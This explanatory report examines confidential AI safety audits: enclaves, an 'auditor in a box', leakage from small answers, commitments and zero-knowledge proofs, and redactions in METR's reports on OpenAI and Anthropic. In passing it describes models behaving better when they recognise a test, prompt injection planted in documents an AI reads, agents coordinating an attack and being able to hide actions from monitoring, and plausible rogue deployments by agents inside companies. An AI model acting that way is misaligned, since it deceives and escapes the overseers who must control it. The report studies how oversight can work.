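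The pilot fell short of the design, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Google's model relied on proprietary software that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all the code, and the check on hidden code did not cover all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, because the build requires private signing keys. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation reports.

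The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud provider could cheat only with the chip maker's help. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, supplied the code that AVERI couldn't read, and verified the attestation. The arrangement protects well against questions accidentally ending up in training data, which may well be the more common problem. It would be much weaker against a developer determined to read them. Most of the paper's authors work at Google or OpenMined. The paper reports that the test ran but gives no scores, so readers can't tell how safe the model is.

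Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

Because code runs only if both sides approve it, the developer sees every analysis in advance and can veto it. An auditor who notices a strange reply and wants to follow it up with new code must get approval again. The contract should therefore limit the grounds for refusal, for example to a real risk that the code would reveal the weights.

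### What an enclave costs

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues measured the cost of running safety tests in an enclave on ordinary processors. They used Llama 3.1, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising and responses to toxic messages.

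| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on the knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, eight cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave ran only about 10% slower than an ordinary processor with the same number of cores, but it cost 2.2 times as much because it needed a larger machine. It cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper puts the overhead at 21.7 times, but by its own figures this is the gap between a GPU and an ordinary processor without an enclave.

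If each of the 500 questions produces a 1,000-token reply, the test would take about 75 hours and cost $29 in the enclave, compared with 41 minutes and $0.60 on the GPU. An auditor could easily afford the difference in cost. The three-day wait would be inconvenient for a model this small, and the same method would be too slow to be practical for a model a hundred times larger.

Most of the overhead comes from running without a GPU, so GPUs with built-in enclaves should remove most of it. Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead as low as fivefold. The write-ups of both OpenMined trials give a figure below 5%, but it comes from NVIDIA and was not measured in the trials. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that the company's newer Blackwell GPUs run models at up to 98% of normal speed with the protection switched on. Because that is a seller's best case,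 an auditor planning a long test should measure the speed first.

Another difficulty is that the largest models don't fit on one chip. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so storing it alone would take 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that enclaves could not yet span several GPUs. According to NVIDIA, up to eight Blackwell GPUs can now work together with encrypted links between them. In larger clusters, the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model even if nobody can read the messages. The paper on the 2024 trial called for research on this risk before anyone relied on clusters. The 2026 pilots did not need a cluster.

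### The "auditor in a box"

A fixed set of questions suits a finished model, but much of the evidence about a developer's conduct is in code, logs and messages, which somebody has to read and interpret. The "auditor in a box", a 2026 proposal, would use an open-source language model to read this confidential material inside an enclave that lets only permitted answers out. It resembles the information barriers designed for inspecting nuclear warheads, except that a language model can judge things that are hard to measure.

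The two sides first sign a plan that fixes the input material, the exact prompts and code, and the form of the answer. For the claim about graders, the developer would feed in the text that its graders received, and the secure hardware would release a single yes or no each week. An ordinary program would block any other output. The same approach might ease the dispute over OpenAI's Slack messages, because a model could search them for engineers' worries about graders without an outsider reading about anyone's health or pay.

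A human auditor would still have to work inside the company to find out which questions are worth asking and turn them into plans, then return periodically to check that the box still receives the real records. Without these visits, a developer could send the box the logs of its well-run training and leave out the rest. The proposal comes with open code and a working prototype, but its creators say the live demonstration isn't ready for regular use.

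The model will sometimes be wrong, and checking many documents makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000, and the plan asks whether any of 5,000 documents describes a violation. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%, so the answer will almost always be yes, even if all of them are harmless. The proposal lets the developer appeal by submitting further evidence or suggesting another question, which the model assesses inside the box. A dishonest developer could keep rewording its appeal until one succeeded, so a public log would record every attempt.

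Appeals correct only the errors that hurt the developer. If the model misses a real violation, the developer has no reason to appeal and the auditor doesn't know there is anything to challenge. The auditor can estimate how often this happens by planting invented violations among the documents.

Documents can also manipulate the model that reads them. A file might contain an instruction for any AI system to report that everything is in order, which is known as prompt injection. This is easier with an open-source model, because a developer can try different wordings on its own copy until one works. It can also happen by accident, because an AI developer's records of its safety tests are full of text written to mislead language models.

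A secret model would be harder to practise against, but the developer might suspect that its answers were designed to leak information. A compromise is to use five models from different auditors and release only the majority answer, although the same trick may work on models with similar training. The contract can also make deliberate manipulation a breach. To enforce that, a human auditor would need to read a random sample of the same documents at the developer's office.

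### How small answers add up

A single yes or no reveals very little, but answers accumulate. With *k* yes-or-no answers, a questioner can distinguish up to 2ᵏ possibilities. Suppose a developer wants to hide that computer code makes up 37% of its training data. There are 101 possible values from 0% to 100%, and 2⁷ is 128, so seven questions are enough:

- More than 50%? No.
- More than 25%? Yes.
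- More than 37%? No.
- More than 31%? Yes.
- More than 34%? Yes.
- More than 35%? Yes.
- More than 36%? Yes.

Together, the answers give the exact figure, even though each seems harmless. If the data comes from ten sources, nine shares determine the tenth, so 63 questions reveal the whole mixture. That would take over a year at one answer a week, but less than three days at one an hour. Written answers can reveal far more. If each word can be any of 2,048 common ones, the model's 100-word summary can carry as much information as 1,100 yes-or-no answers.

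Small answers can reveal short, valuable secrets, such as a data mixture or a setting that makes training work better, but they put the model's weights in much less danger. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each contain 8 trillion bits, which would take about 250,000 years to extract at one single-bit answer a second.

A limit on the number of answers helps but isn't enough, because even seven can be too many if they all concern the same figure. The developer therefore needs to review the questions as a set. Asking the same question every week leaks much less information than asking a new one each time. If both sides are 99% sure that the weekly answer about graders will be no, each answer conveys about 0.08 bits on average, or roughly 4 bits a year. The log of appeals needs a limit too, since the model would publish a few words about each successful appeal under the proposal.

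### Can the two sides trust the hardware?

Researchers have found several kinds of weakness in enclaves. Side-channel attacks infer secrets from signals such as timing or patterns of memory use. Fault injection disturbs a chip so that it makes an error the attacker can exploit, and other attacks corrupt the processor's record of where data is in memory. Some of these attacks require control of the machine or physical access to it, which the machine's operator has.

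Chip makers fix many of these flaws, and attestation reports show which firmware version a chip is running, so an auditor or developer can refuse to send anything to an outdated machine. That doesn't protect against a flaw that only an attacker knows about. A leak would also hurt the developer more, because it can't recall stolen weights, whereas the auditor can write new questions. Developers will therefore prefer to host the enclave themselves, which gives them the best opportunity to attack it and read the questions. A neutral host would be fairer, if the developer agreed to send its weights there.

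Both sides also have to trust the chip maker. If it mishandles its signing keys, someone could forge attestation reports. Outsiders also can't inspect the lowest layers of its software. Trask and colleagues reply that these layers are the same for every customer, so an operator can't alter them to target a particular test. This argument is reasonable for two companies that already depend on the same few chip makers, but it would reassure rival governments much less, especially if the chips came from one of their countries.

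Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware. Faking the result would then require breaking every enclave, but stealing the weights or the questions would require breaking only one. The approach makes sense if both sides worry more about a false result than about a leak, which is rarely the case with frontier weights. Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust the chip maker, but Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower. Tlaie and Farrell treat enclaves as one layer of protection alongside on-site rules and contracts.

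### Is the tested model the one that customers use?

A developer may be tempted to submit a cautious model for testing and sell a more compliant one because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, a model's commercial usefulness can conflict with its performance in an audit. Attestation during the test can include a hash of the weights, but that hash doesn't show which model the developer runs on its other machines.

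Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public service in enclaves as well. Before the service starts, the enclave compares the hash of its model with the one in the published audit result, and shuts down if they differ. Each reply to a customer then comes with a signed record linking it to the audited model. This would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version. But it works only if the developer serves its customers from enclaves, which isn't necessary for running a few tests in one.

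Developers and cloud companies have other reasons to adopt secure hardware. Anthropic has been developing servers that can prove they are trustworthy before they decrypt any data, to protect its model weights and its users' data. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a Microsoft service already publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

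Even when the hashes match exactly, a test may not show how the product behaves. Schnabl and colleagues would let a developer test a compressed copy and prove that it came from the full model, but their compressed Llama scored 7.5 percentage points lower on the knowledge test than the 16-bit version. An auditor could therefore miss a dangerous ability that compression had weakened. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it does with customers, which can't be detected by comparing hashes. If the developer changes the system prompt or adds a tool, the weights will still match although the product has changed, so the auditor has to decide which changes require a new test.

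## Can a cryptographic proof take the place of disclosure?

In principle, a developer could use a cryptographic proof to show mathematically that a claim about its secret weights or training logs is true, without letting the auditor see them. Unlike a secure enclave, this doesn't require anyone to trust a chip maker. The developer first makes a commitment, which fixes the secret data before anyone asks questions about it.

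### Commitments and Merkle trees

Suppose a developer wants to commit to a message *m*, such as one entry in a training log. It picks a long random number *r* and computes

*c* = *H*(*m*, *r*)

where *H* is a hash function, like those that fingerprint the software in an enclave. The developer gives *c* to the auditor and keeps *m* and *r*. It can later open the commitment by revealing both, and the auditor recomputes the hash to see whether it matches.

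A good commitment is hiding, which means that *c* reveals nothing useful about *m*. Without the random number, if the entry could only be "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both words and see which one matches. A 256-bit *r* prevents this because nobody can try all 2²⁵⁶ values. The commitment must also be binding, which means that the developer can't find a different message and random number that produce the same *c*. Such pairs exist, but with a good 256-bit hash it would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find one. A developer can therefore publish *c* without revealing a trade secret, but can't later replace the entry with a more favorable one.

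A Merkle tree does the same for a whole log. Suppose the log has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries. The developer commits to each entry, then hashes the commitments in pairs, which leaves 524,288 values. It keeps hashing the results in pairs until, after 20 rounds, a single value remains, called the root. The root is 32 bytes long and would change if anyone altered any entry.

To open one entry, the developer reveals its *m* and *r* and, from each of the 20 rounds, the hash that the entry's branch was paired with. The auditor computes the entry's commitment, hashes it with the first of these 20 values, hashes the result with the second, and so on. If the entry is the original one, the last hash matches the root. The 20 values take up 640 bytes and reveal nothing about the other entries. A log of a billion entries would need 30 values.

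This makes random sampling of logs much harder to cheat. The developer hands over the root before the auditor chooses which entries to read. The developer can still refuse to open a chosen entry, but it can't replace the entry or claim that it never existed.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses Merkle trees to let a provider commit to every intermediate number behind a reply, then reveal only those along a path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check about 12. But the provider also has to reveal the weights along that path, so each check would expose a little of a secret model.

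### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer prove a statement about committed data without opening any of it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, define its main properties for an audit:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest developer can produce a proof that the auditor will accept.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating developer has only a negligible chance of getting a proof accepted.
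- Zero knowledge: the auditor learns that the statement is true and nothing else about the hidden data.

The last property applies only to the proof, so the auditor still learns the statement being proved. If a developer proves that its model scored 41% on a test, the auditor learns the score, and enough such results can together reveal a secret, just as a series of yes-or-no answers can.

An auditor can check a calculation without seeing it. In simplified form, the developer's software encodes the calculation as one polynomial and the rules it should have followed as another, so that the two are identical if every step was right. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so the auditor picks a point at random and checks that both have the same value there. If the degree is about a million (2²⁰) and there are 2¹²⁴ points to choose from, a false claim passes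 with a probability of at most 2²⁰ ÷ 2¹²⁴, or 2⁻¹⁰⁴. The developer has to commit to its polynomials before the point is picked, because it could easily cheat if it knew the point. Random masking keeps the values it reveals from giving away the data.

The software usually computes the "random" point from a hash of everything the developer has committed to so far. The developer can then produce the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it years later.

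### Turning a model into a circuit

The statement has to be a matter of arithmetic, which suits language models because they mostly multiply and add. Take a toy model with two secret weights, 3 and 5. Given the inputs 4 and 1, it outputs 4 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 17. A circuit for this model is a list of equations, one for each step:

- *a* = 4 × *w*₁
- *b* = 1 × *w*₂
- *y* = *a* + *b*

The developer proves that it knows weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ that match its commitment and satisfy the equations with *y* = 17. Some steps in a real model, such as exponentials, are neither additions nor multiplications. The circuit includes a table of inputs and correct outputs for those steps, and the developer proves that each input-output pair it used is in the table.

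The circuits for real models are very large. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving the output of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. When the model processes 16,384 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), the proof involves about 600 billion committed numbers and 700 billion table lookups.

Rounding causes more trouble than size. Models normally run on floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step, and the result can change with the order in which a chip adds numbers. A proof needs one exact answer, so researchers usually convert the model to whole numbers first. The circuit also works with remainders after division by a large prime, much as a clock does with 12. The developer therefore has to prove that no number grew large enough to wrap round. Otherwise, the developer could pass off a wrong result that leaves the same remainder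 as the correct one.

To prove a test score, the circuit includes the scoring as well. The protocol of Liang and colleagues runs in this order:

1. The auditor decides how to score the model and which scores are acceptable. The developer turns the model and the scoring rule into a circuit.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test questions and sends them.
4. The developer runs the test and returns the score, with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

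The developer can't tune the model to the questions, because the weights are fixed before the questions arrive. But the developer sees the questions, which a secure enclave would have prevented, so the auditor will need new ones for the next audit.

### The largest models and the lowest costs

In 2024 a cryptographic proof could take the place of disclosure only for small models. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presented ZKAudit, which lets a developer privately compute any function of its model or training data and publish the answer with a proof. A rightsholder could use it to find out whether a developer had trained on a copyrighted work. ZKAudit could also prove the training itself, but only for image classifiers and simple recommender systems.

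Language models followed quickly. The table gives the main results, with a dash where the source cited gives no figure.

| System | Model size | Time to make a proof | Cost | Hides the weights? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Up to 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per run of the model | – | Yes | Solberg |
| zkLLMPoT, October 2026 | 13 billion | 131 seconds, for the operations tested | – | Yes, by design | Liang and colleagues |
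| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 6.4 cents; 41–50 times the computing time of the model itself | No | Solberg |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | 400 billion | About 110 tokens per second | 72–94 times the GPU time of the model itself | Yes | Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) |

Qu, Sun and colleagues developed a system in *zkGPT* that proved GPT-2 inference in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured another system, DeepProve, which took nearly nine minutes for GPT-2 Large with a context of only 16 tokens. The two figures come from different hardware, so they aren't directly comparable.

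FlashProve, from Anthropic and academic and industry collaborators, is the largest advance. It ran on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model that uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for any one token. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve averages about nine seconds for 1,024 tokens on one H100 GPU, which costs less than a cent if the GPU rents for $3 an hour. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, but one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. An auditor can check each proof in 21 seconds on a single processor thread.

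At these prices, cost is no longer a good reason to refuse a proof in an audit. Using Sable on 500 test questions of 4,096 tokens each would take about 13 hours and cost $32. Proving every reply to customers would be far too expensive, but a developer could commit to all of them at little cost and prove a small random sample. If it proved one reply in 1,000 at 94 times the normal computing time, its total computing time would rise by about 9%. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems has proposed a related approach for open models, CommitLLM, in which the provider commits during normal service and is audited afterwards.

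The limits of these systems matter more than the price. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, which may also be a trade secret. It handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, and by default it proves only one token of the reply. One token is enough for a multiple-choice question but not for a long answer about growing a pathogen. FlashProve can also check every token, but by a looser standard that doesn't require each one to be the model's top choice.

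The proofs also concern the whole-number version of the model, and customers may be using the floating-point original. In Sable, the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B have the same most likely next token at 86% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers compared 192 ordinary floating-point replies with FlashProve's whole-number model, and none matched its top-ranked token at every position. This is to be expected, because if two versions agreed on 93% of tokens, independently each time, they would agree throughout a 100-token reply less than once in 1,000 attempts.

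For many tests such differences may hardly matter. Two newer Qwen models lost at most 1.6 percentage points on a broad knowledge test when Solberg converted them. But an auditor looking for a rare dangerous behaviour can't assume that the conversion preserved it. Developers could solve this by serving customers the whole-number version, with some loss of quality. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to have a method that needs no conversion and also keeps hidden prompts and reasoning secret. So far this is one independent researcher's work, and its main proof took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

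Proofs of training are far less practical. Liang and colleagues cite a system called Kaizen, which takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image model. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Their own system avoids this delay by proving only how well the finished model performs, so its proofs reveal nothing about how the developer trained the model.

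### Proving that no grader saw the chain of thought

A performance score is no help with the claim about graders, so the developer has to prove something about its logs instead.

The developer could commit to a log with one entry for each time a grader scored an attempt. Each entry would contain the model's chain of thought and the exact text the grader received. The developer would then prove that the grader's text in every entry is free of any run of, say, 20 consecutive words from the chain of thought. Comparing texts takes much less arithmetic than running a language model, so such a proof should be practical. It would cover every entry in the log, whereas a sample might miss a rare error, and the auditor wouldn't see any training tasks.

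The rule needs careful wording. A summary of the reasoning would pass, although a grader could learn much the same from it, but a harmless final answer that repeats a long sentence from the reasoning would fail. The two sides would have to test the rule on invented transcripts before the developer committed to anything.

Even with a perfect rule, the developer has proved only that the committed entries are clean, not that they match what the graders read. Suppose the logging code records a grader's input just before a faulty script adds the chain of thought to it. Every entry would be clean and the proof would be valid, but the graders would have read the reasoning without anyone having lied. Since the known failures at OpenAI and Anthropic were accidents, this kind of error is at least as worrying as deliberate forgery.

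The developer could also prove that the committed grader model, given the logged text, produces the logged score. If the grader had actually read something longer, many of the scores would not match. The mismatches would probably expose the faulty script, but a dishonest developer could replace the scores along with the text. To rule that out, the developer would have to prove that the logged scores led to the finished weights. This requires a proof of training, which nobody can yet produce for a large language model.

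Completeness is a separate problem because an auditor cannot tell from the root whether entries are missing. If graders scored 1.2 million attempts and the tree has 1,048,576 entries, more than 150,000 are missing. The auditor has to get the true number of attempts from somewhere else, such as the developer's records of computing use. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes monitoring that would identify every forward pass (a single run of data through a model) and record when it happened and on which hardware. An auditor could compare the number of grader runs with the number of log entries, but only if the monitoring covered every machine the developer used.

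For this claim, a proof can replace reading the logs, but the auditor still needs the code, and probably a few days on site, to find out where the logs came from.

### Claims that don't fit in a circuit

Many safety claims depend on judgement, such as a developer's claim that its managers took a warning from the safety team seriously, or that its tests are good enough to justify a release. A cryptographic proof cannot settle such claims, because no circuit contains an equation for "good enough". A developer can prove that its model gave a dangerous answer to fewer than 1% of 500 questions, but someone who understands biology has to decide whether they were the right questions. Other claims depend on conduct that leaves no record, such as what an executive told an engineer in a corridor. A proof also covers only the question someone thought to ask, so an auditor who receives nothing but proofs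 cannot notice a strange transcript and follow it up.

Proofs also shift some of the trust to the proof system. FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol that its creators verified mathematically, and the running software. Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that all three match. Someone has to check whether they do, and few safety auditors are cryptographers.

Proofs work best on narrow facts that change often, such as whether customers are still getting the model that auditors examined. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a verification workshop, describes this check as feasible with current methods and commercially useful, because developers also want to know if an intruder has tampered with a model. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them stops being true, and a failed proof could trigger that. They would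 combine such automated monitoring with periodic in-depth assessments of things that change more slowly, such as safety culture, which people would still have to carry out.

Supporters of cryptographic methods have a good reply to much of this, which is that a developer can commit to its records now and prove claims about them later. A commitment takes almost no computation, reveals nothing about the records, and can be made before anyone knows what an auditor will need to ask. The developer could commit every day to its grader logs, internal test results, and minutes of release decisions, and send the root hash to a third party that records the date. If a new kind of training error came to light two years later, an auditor could check old runs for it, perhaps with proofs that need much less computation than today's. Someone with permission to read the minutes could also confirm that nobody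 had rewritten them after an accident, though not that the managers had judged well.

Daily commitments also make lying harder, even though a developer can commit to a false log as easily as to a true one. A developer that must commit the same day has to guess which facts it will later need to hide, which it would already know if it could invent the records after a scandal. It also has to keep the false log consistent with everything else it has committed to.

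The reply holds only if the developer keeps the original data and the random numbers. If it deletes either, nobody can open the commitment, and the auditor knows only that something once existed. The developer's lawyers may also object that opponents in a lawsuit could use a dated list of sealed records to see exactly what to demand. If the developer chooses which records to commit to, it might therefore include only those it expects to be harmless. The audit contract should specify which records the developer must commit to, how soon after creating them, and how many years it must keep them.

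## Who decides what an audit report may reveal?

Most developers that gave auditors access in 2025 and 2026 kept some power over what the auditors could publish. Their contracts differed in how much the developer could remove and whether the auditor could tell readers that material had been removed. These terms matter as much as access, because if an auditor sees everything but can publish little of it, the public has to trust the auditor about the rest.

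### Five possible rules

Suppose an auditor samples a developer's training logs and finds that graders saw the model's reasoning in 3% of episodes, although the developer had claimed they never did. All the affected episodes come from a new kind of training task that no competitor knows about. A good publication rule would let the auditor report the error without revealing the task.

The developer has the most control when the full text needs its approval. It can refuse without giving a reason, ask for a milder summary in return for approval, or delay its decision until nobody uses the model any more. If the audit itself is confidential, the public won't know that a finding was withheld. This rule protects the secret task best, but a lawyer may still approve a sentence without noticing that a specialist could infer the task from it.

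If the developer can veto only confidential facts, auditors are free to write their own opinions, but they need the developer's consent to publish anything they learned inside the company. The 3% figure is also confidential, so the developer can remove it and leave only a vague remark about weaknesses in training. The auditor can also reveal the secret by accident. For example, a rival who read a recommendation to hide reasoning from graders "when models bargain with each other" would learn what the tasks were about.

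Redaction on listed grounds lets the developer remove only information that falls into categories named in the contract, such as customer data or the model's architecture. How much it can remove depends heavily on the wording. The category "details of training" would cover the 3%, but "instructions that would let a competitor reproduce a training method" would not. The list can also be too short, so if nobody thought to include launch dates, the auditor is free to publish one.

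If the developer may only comment, it reads a draft and points out mistakes and secrets, but the auditor decides what to change. The auditor can publish the 3% figure, but may tone the finding down so that the developer will invite it back. It may also misjudge what would help a competitor, because it knows less than the developer about what competitors have already worked out.

The developer has the least control if the auditor can publish everything after an agreed delay. Security researchers do something similar when they report a flaw privately and give the maker time to fix it before publishing. A delay works well for a jailbreak that the developer can fix in the meantime. It works less well for a training method, which may still be valuable after 90 days, and it doesn't work at all for instructions for growing a pathogen. A long delay can also hide a bad finding when it matters most,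 such as before the developer releases the model.

Real contracts mix these rules. They also have to specify whether the auditor may disclose that the developer removed something. If the auditor may not, readers can't tell whether a report lists no serious problems because the auditor found none or because the developer removed them.

### From GPT-5 to the summer of 2026

In its early work with AI companies, METR examined GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. The work was not meant to inform the public, and according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found. METR asks people not to call this work an audit.

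In 2025 METR published a detailed evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* notes that METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's lawyers reviewed the report. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed what the published version left out:

- further details and the specific wording of an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
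- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August.

Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report METR did not intend as formal oversight.

The checklist is the most important of these omissions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to it made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Readers learned that the answers were reassuring but couldn't see METR's exact questions, and a loosely worded question is easier to answer reassuringly. Sato's account may be accurate, but readers can't check this part of it.

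In October 2025, Anthropic and METR tried a different division of labour. Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work or otherwise contribute to a catastrophe, and METR reviewed it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic had shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could also judge whether the redactions hid anything important.

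Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could use. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

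METR was unusually open about the limits of this arrangement. It mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it explained that its work depends on good relationships with them.

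A company could also withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. This protects a company that joins in good faith and then finds it can't take part without revealing a secret. But a company could also withdraw after reading a damning private report, and the public would never hear of it. METR still published an unfavorable conclusion, that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though they could not have made them very robust.

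OpenAI also redacted METR and Redwood Research's August report on the Hugging Face break-in. The version reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. According to Reuters, the investigators also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting.

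A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could redact it, refuse future access or stop providing free use of its models. That goes too far, because financial auditors also keep their clients' secrets, and OpenAI did not stop the investigators from describing how its agents had coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. But the commenter has a point about less visible influence, because people reading the report can see where text was blacked out but can't tell whether a sentence was softened.

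METR and Redwood accepted tighter terms for their summer pilot at OpenAI, which examined the system that monitors the company's agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but CNA reports that the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and that they had no right to disclose those redactions independently. The evaluators expected more transparency in future evaluations.

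Keeping the long report private made sense because instructions for evading a monitor could help an intruder or a misbehaving agent. The public summary still disclosed that agents could have used one exploit to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The ban on disclosing redactions is harder to defend. An attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing that OpenAI removed two passages, but readers would know that the published weaknesses may not be the worst ones.

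### The redacted report on Anthropic

The heaviest known redactions are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, because it was concerned that dangerous abilities could appear suddenly if AI greatly accelerates its own development. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

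The main conclusions survived. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes them at length:

- Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.
- Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
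- The use of AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration.
- METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months.

The redactions weaken the conclusion about bottlenecks more than the benchmark estimate. Readers know what the estimate is based on and how uncertain it is, but they can't check the conclusion about bottlenecks in the same way because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR also disclosed that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, which gives other researchers good reason to want to see the evidence too.

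Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data METR had used, and METR replaced it with a summary. The summary mentions internal benchmark scores, measures of computing use, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it all together. The redacted evidence may therefore not all support the same conclusion.

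Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

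The argument against publishing a road map for AI development doesn't depend on Anthropic's profits. If AI is dangerously accelerating its own development, a public account of how to do this could help every other developer, including those with weaker safeguards, and nobody could retract it. Governments need to know how fast development is moving, but that doesn't require making the methods public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had already set out this general approach. Because some safety information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, the company shows it to evaluators and has them report their evidence and conclusions.

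McCandlish accepts that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He thinks Anthropic made the right trade-off but says the company is still assessing the pros and cons. METR wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

That problem is worse in AI safety than in accounting. An accountant applies published rules, so readers know roughly what the accountant checked. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, and her argument applies to METR's judgement as much as anyone's.

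Readers also can't easily tell how many of Anthropic's cuts the road-map argument justifies. The argument clearly justifies withholding a description of a new training method. It may also justify withholding even a figure alone for how much the method helped, since rivals could learn from it which line of research works. Anthropic decided what to cut itself, in the month it planned to sell shares to the public for the first time, so it had commercial reasons for making the same cuts. Readers would have better grounds to accept the cuts if someone outside the company had compared each one with the stated reason.

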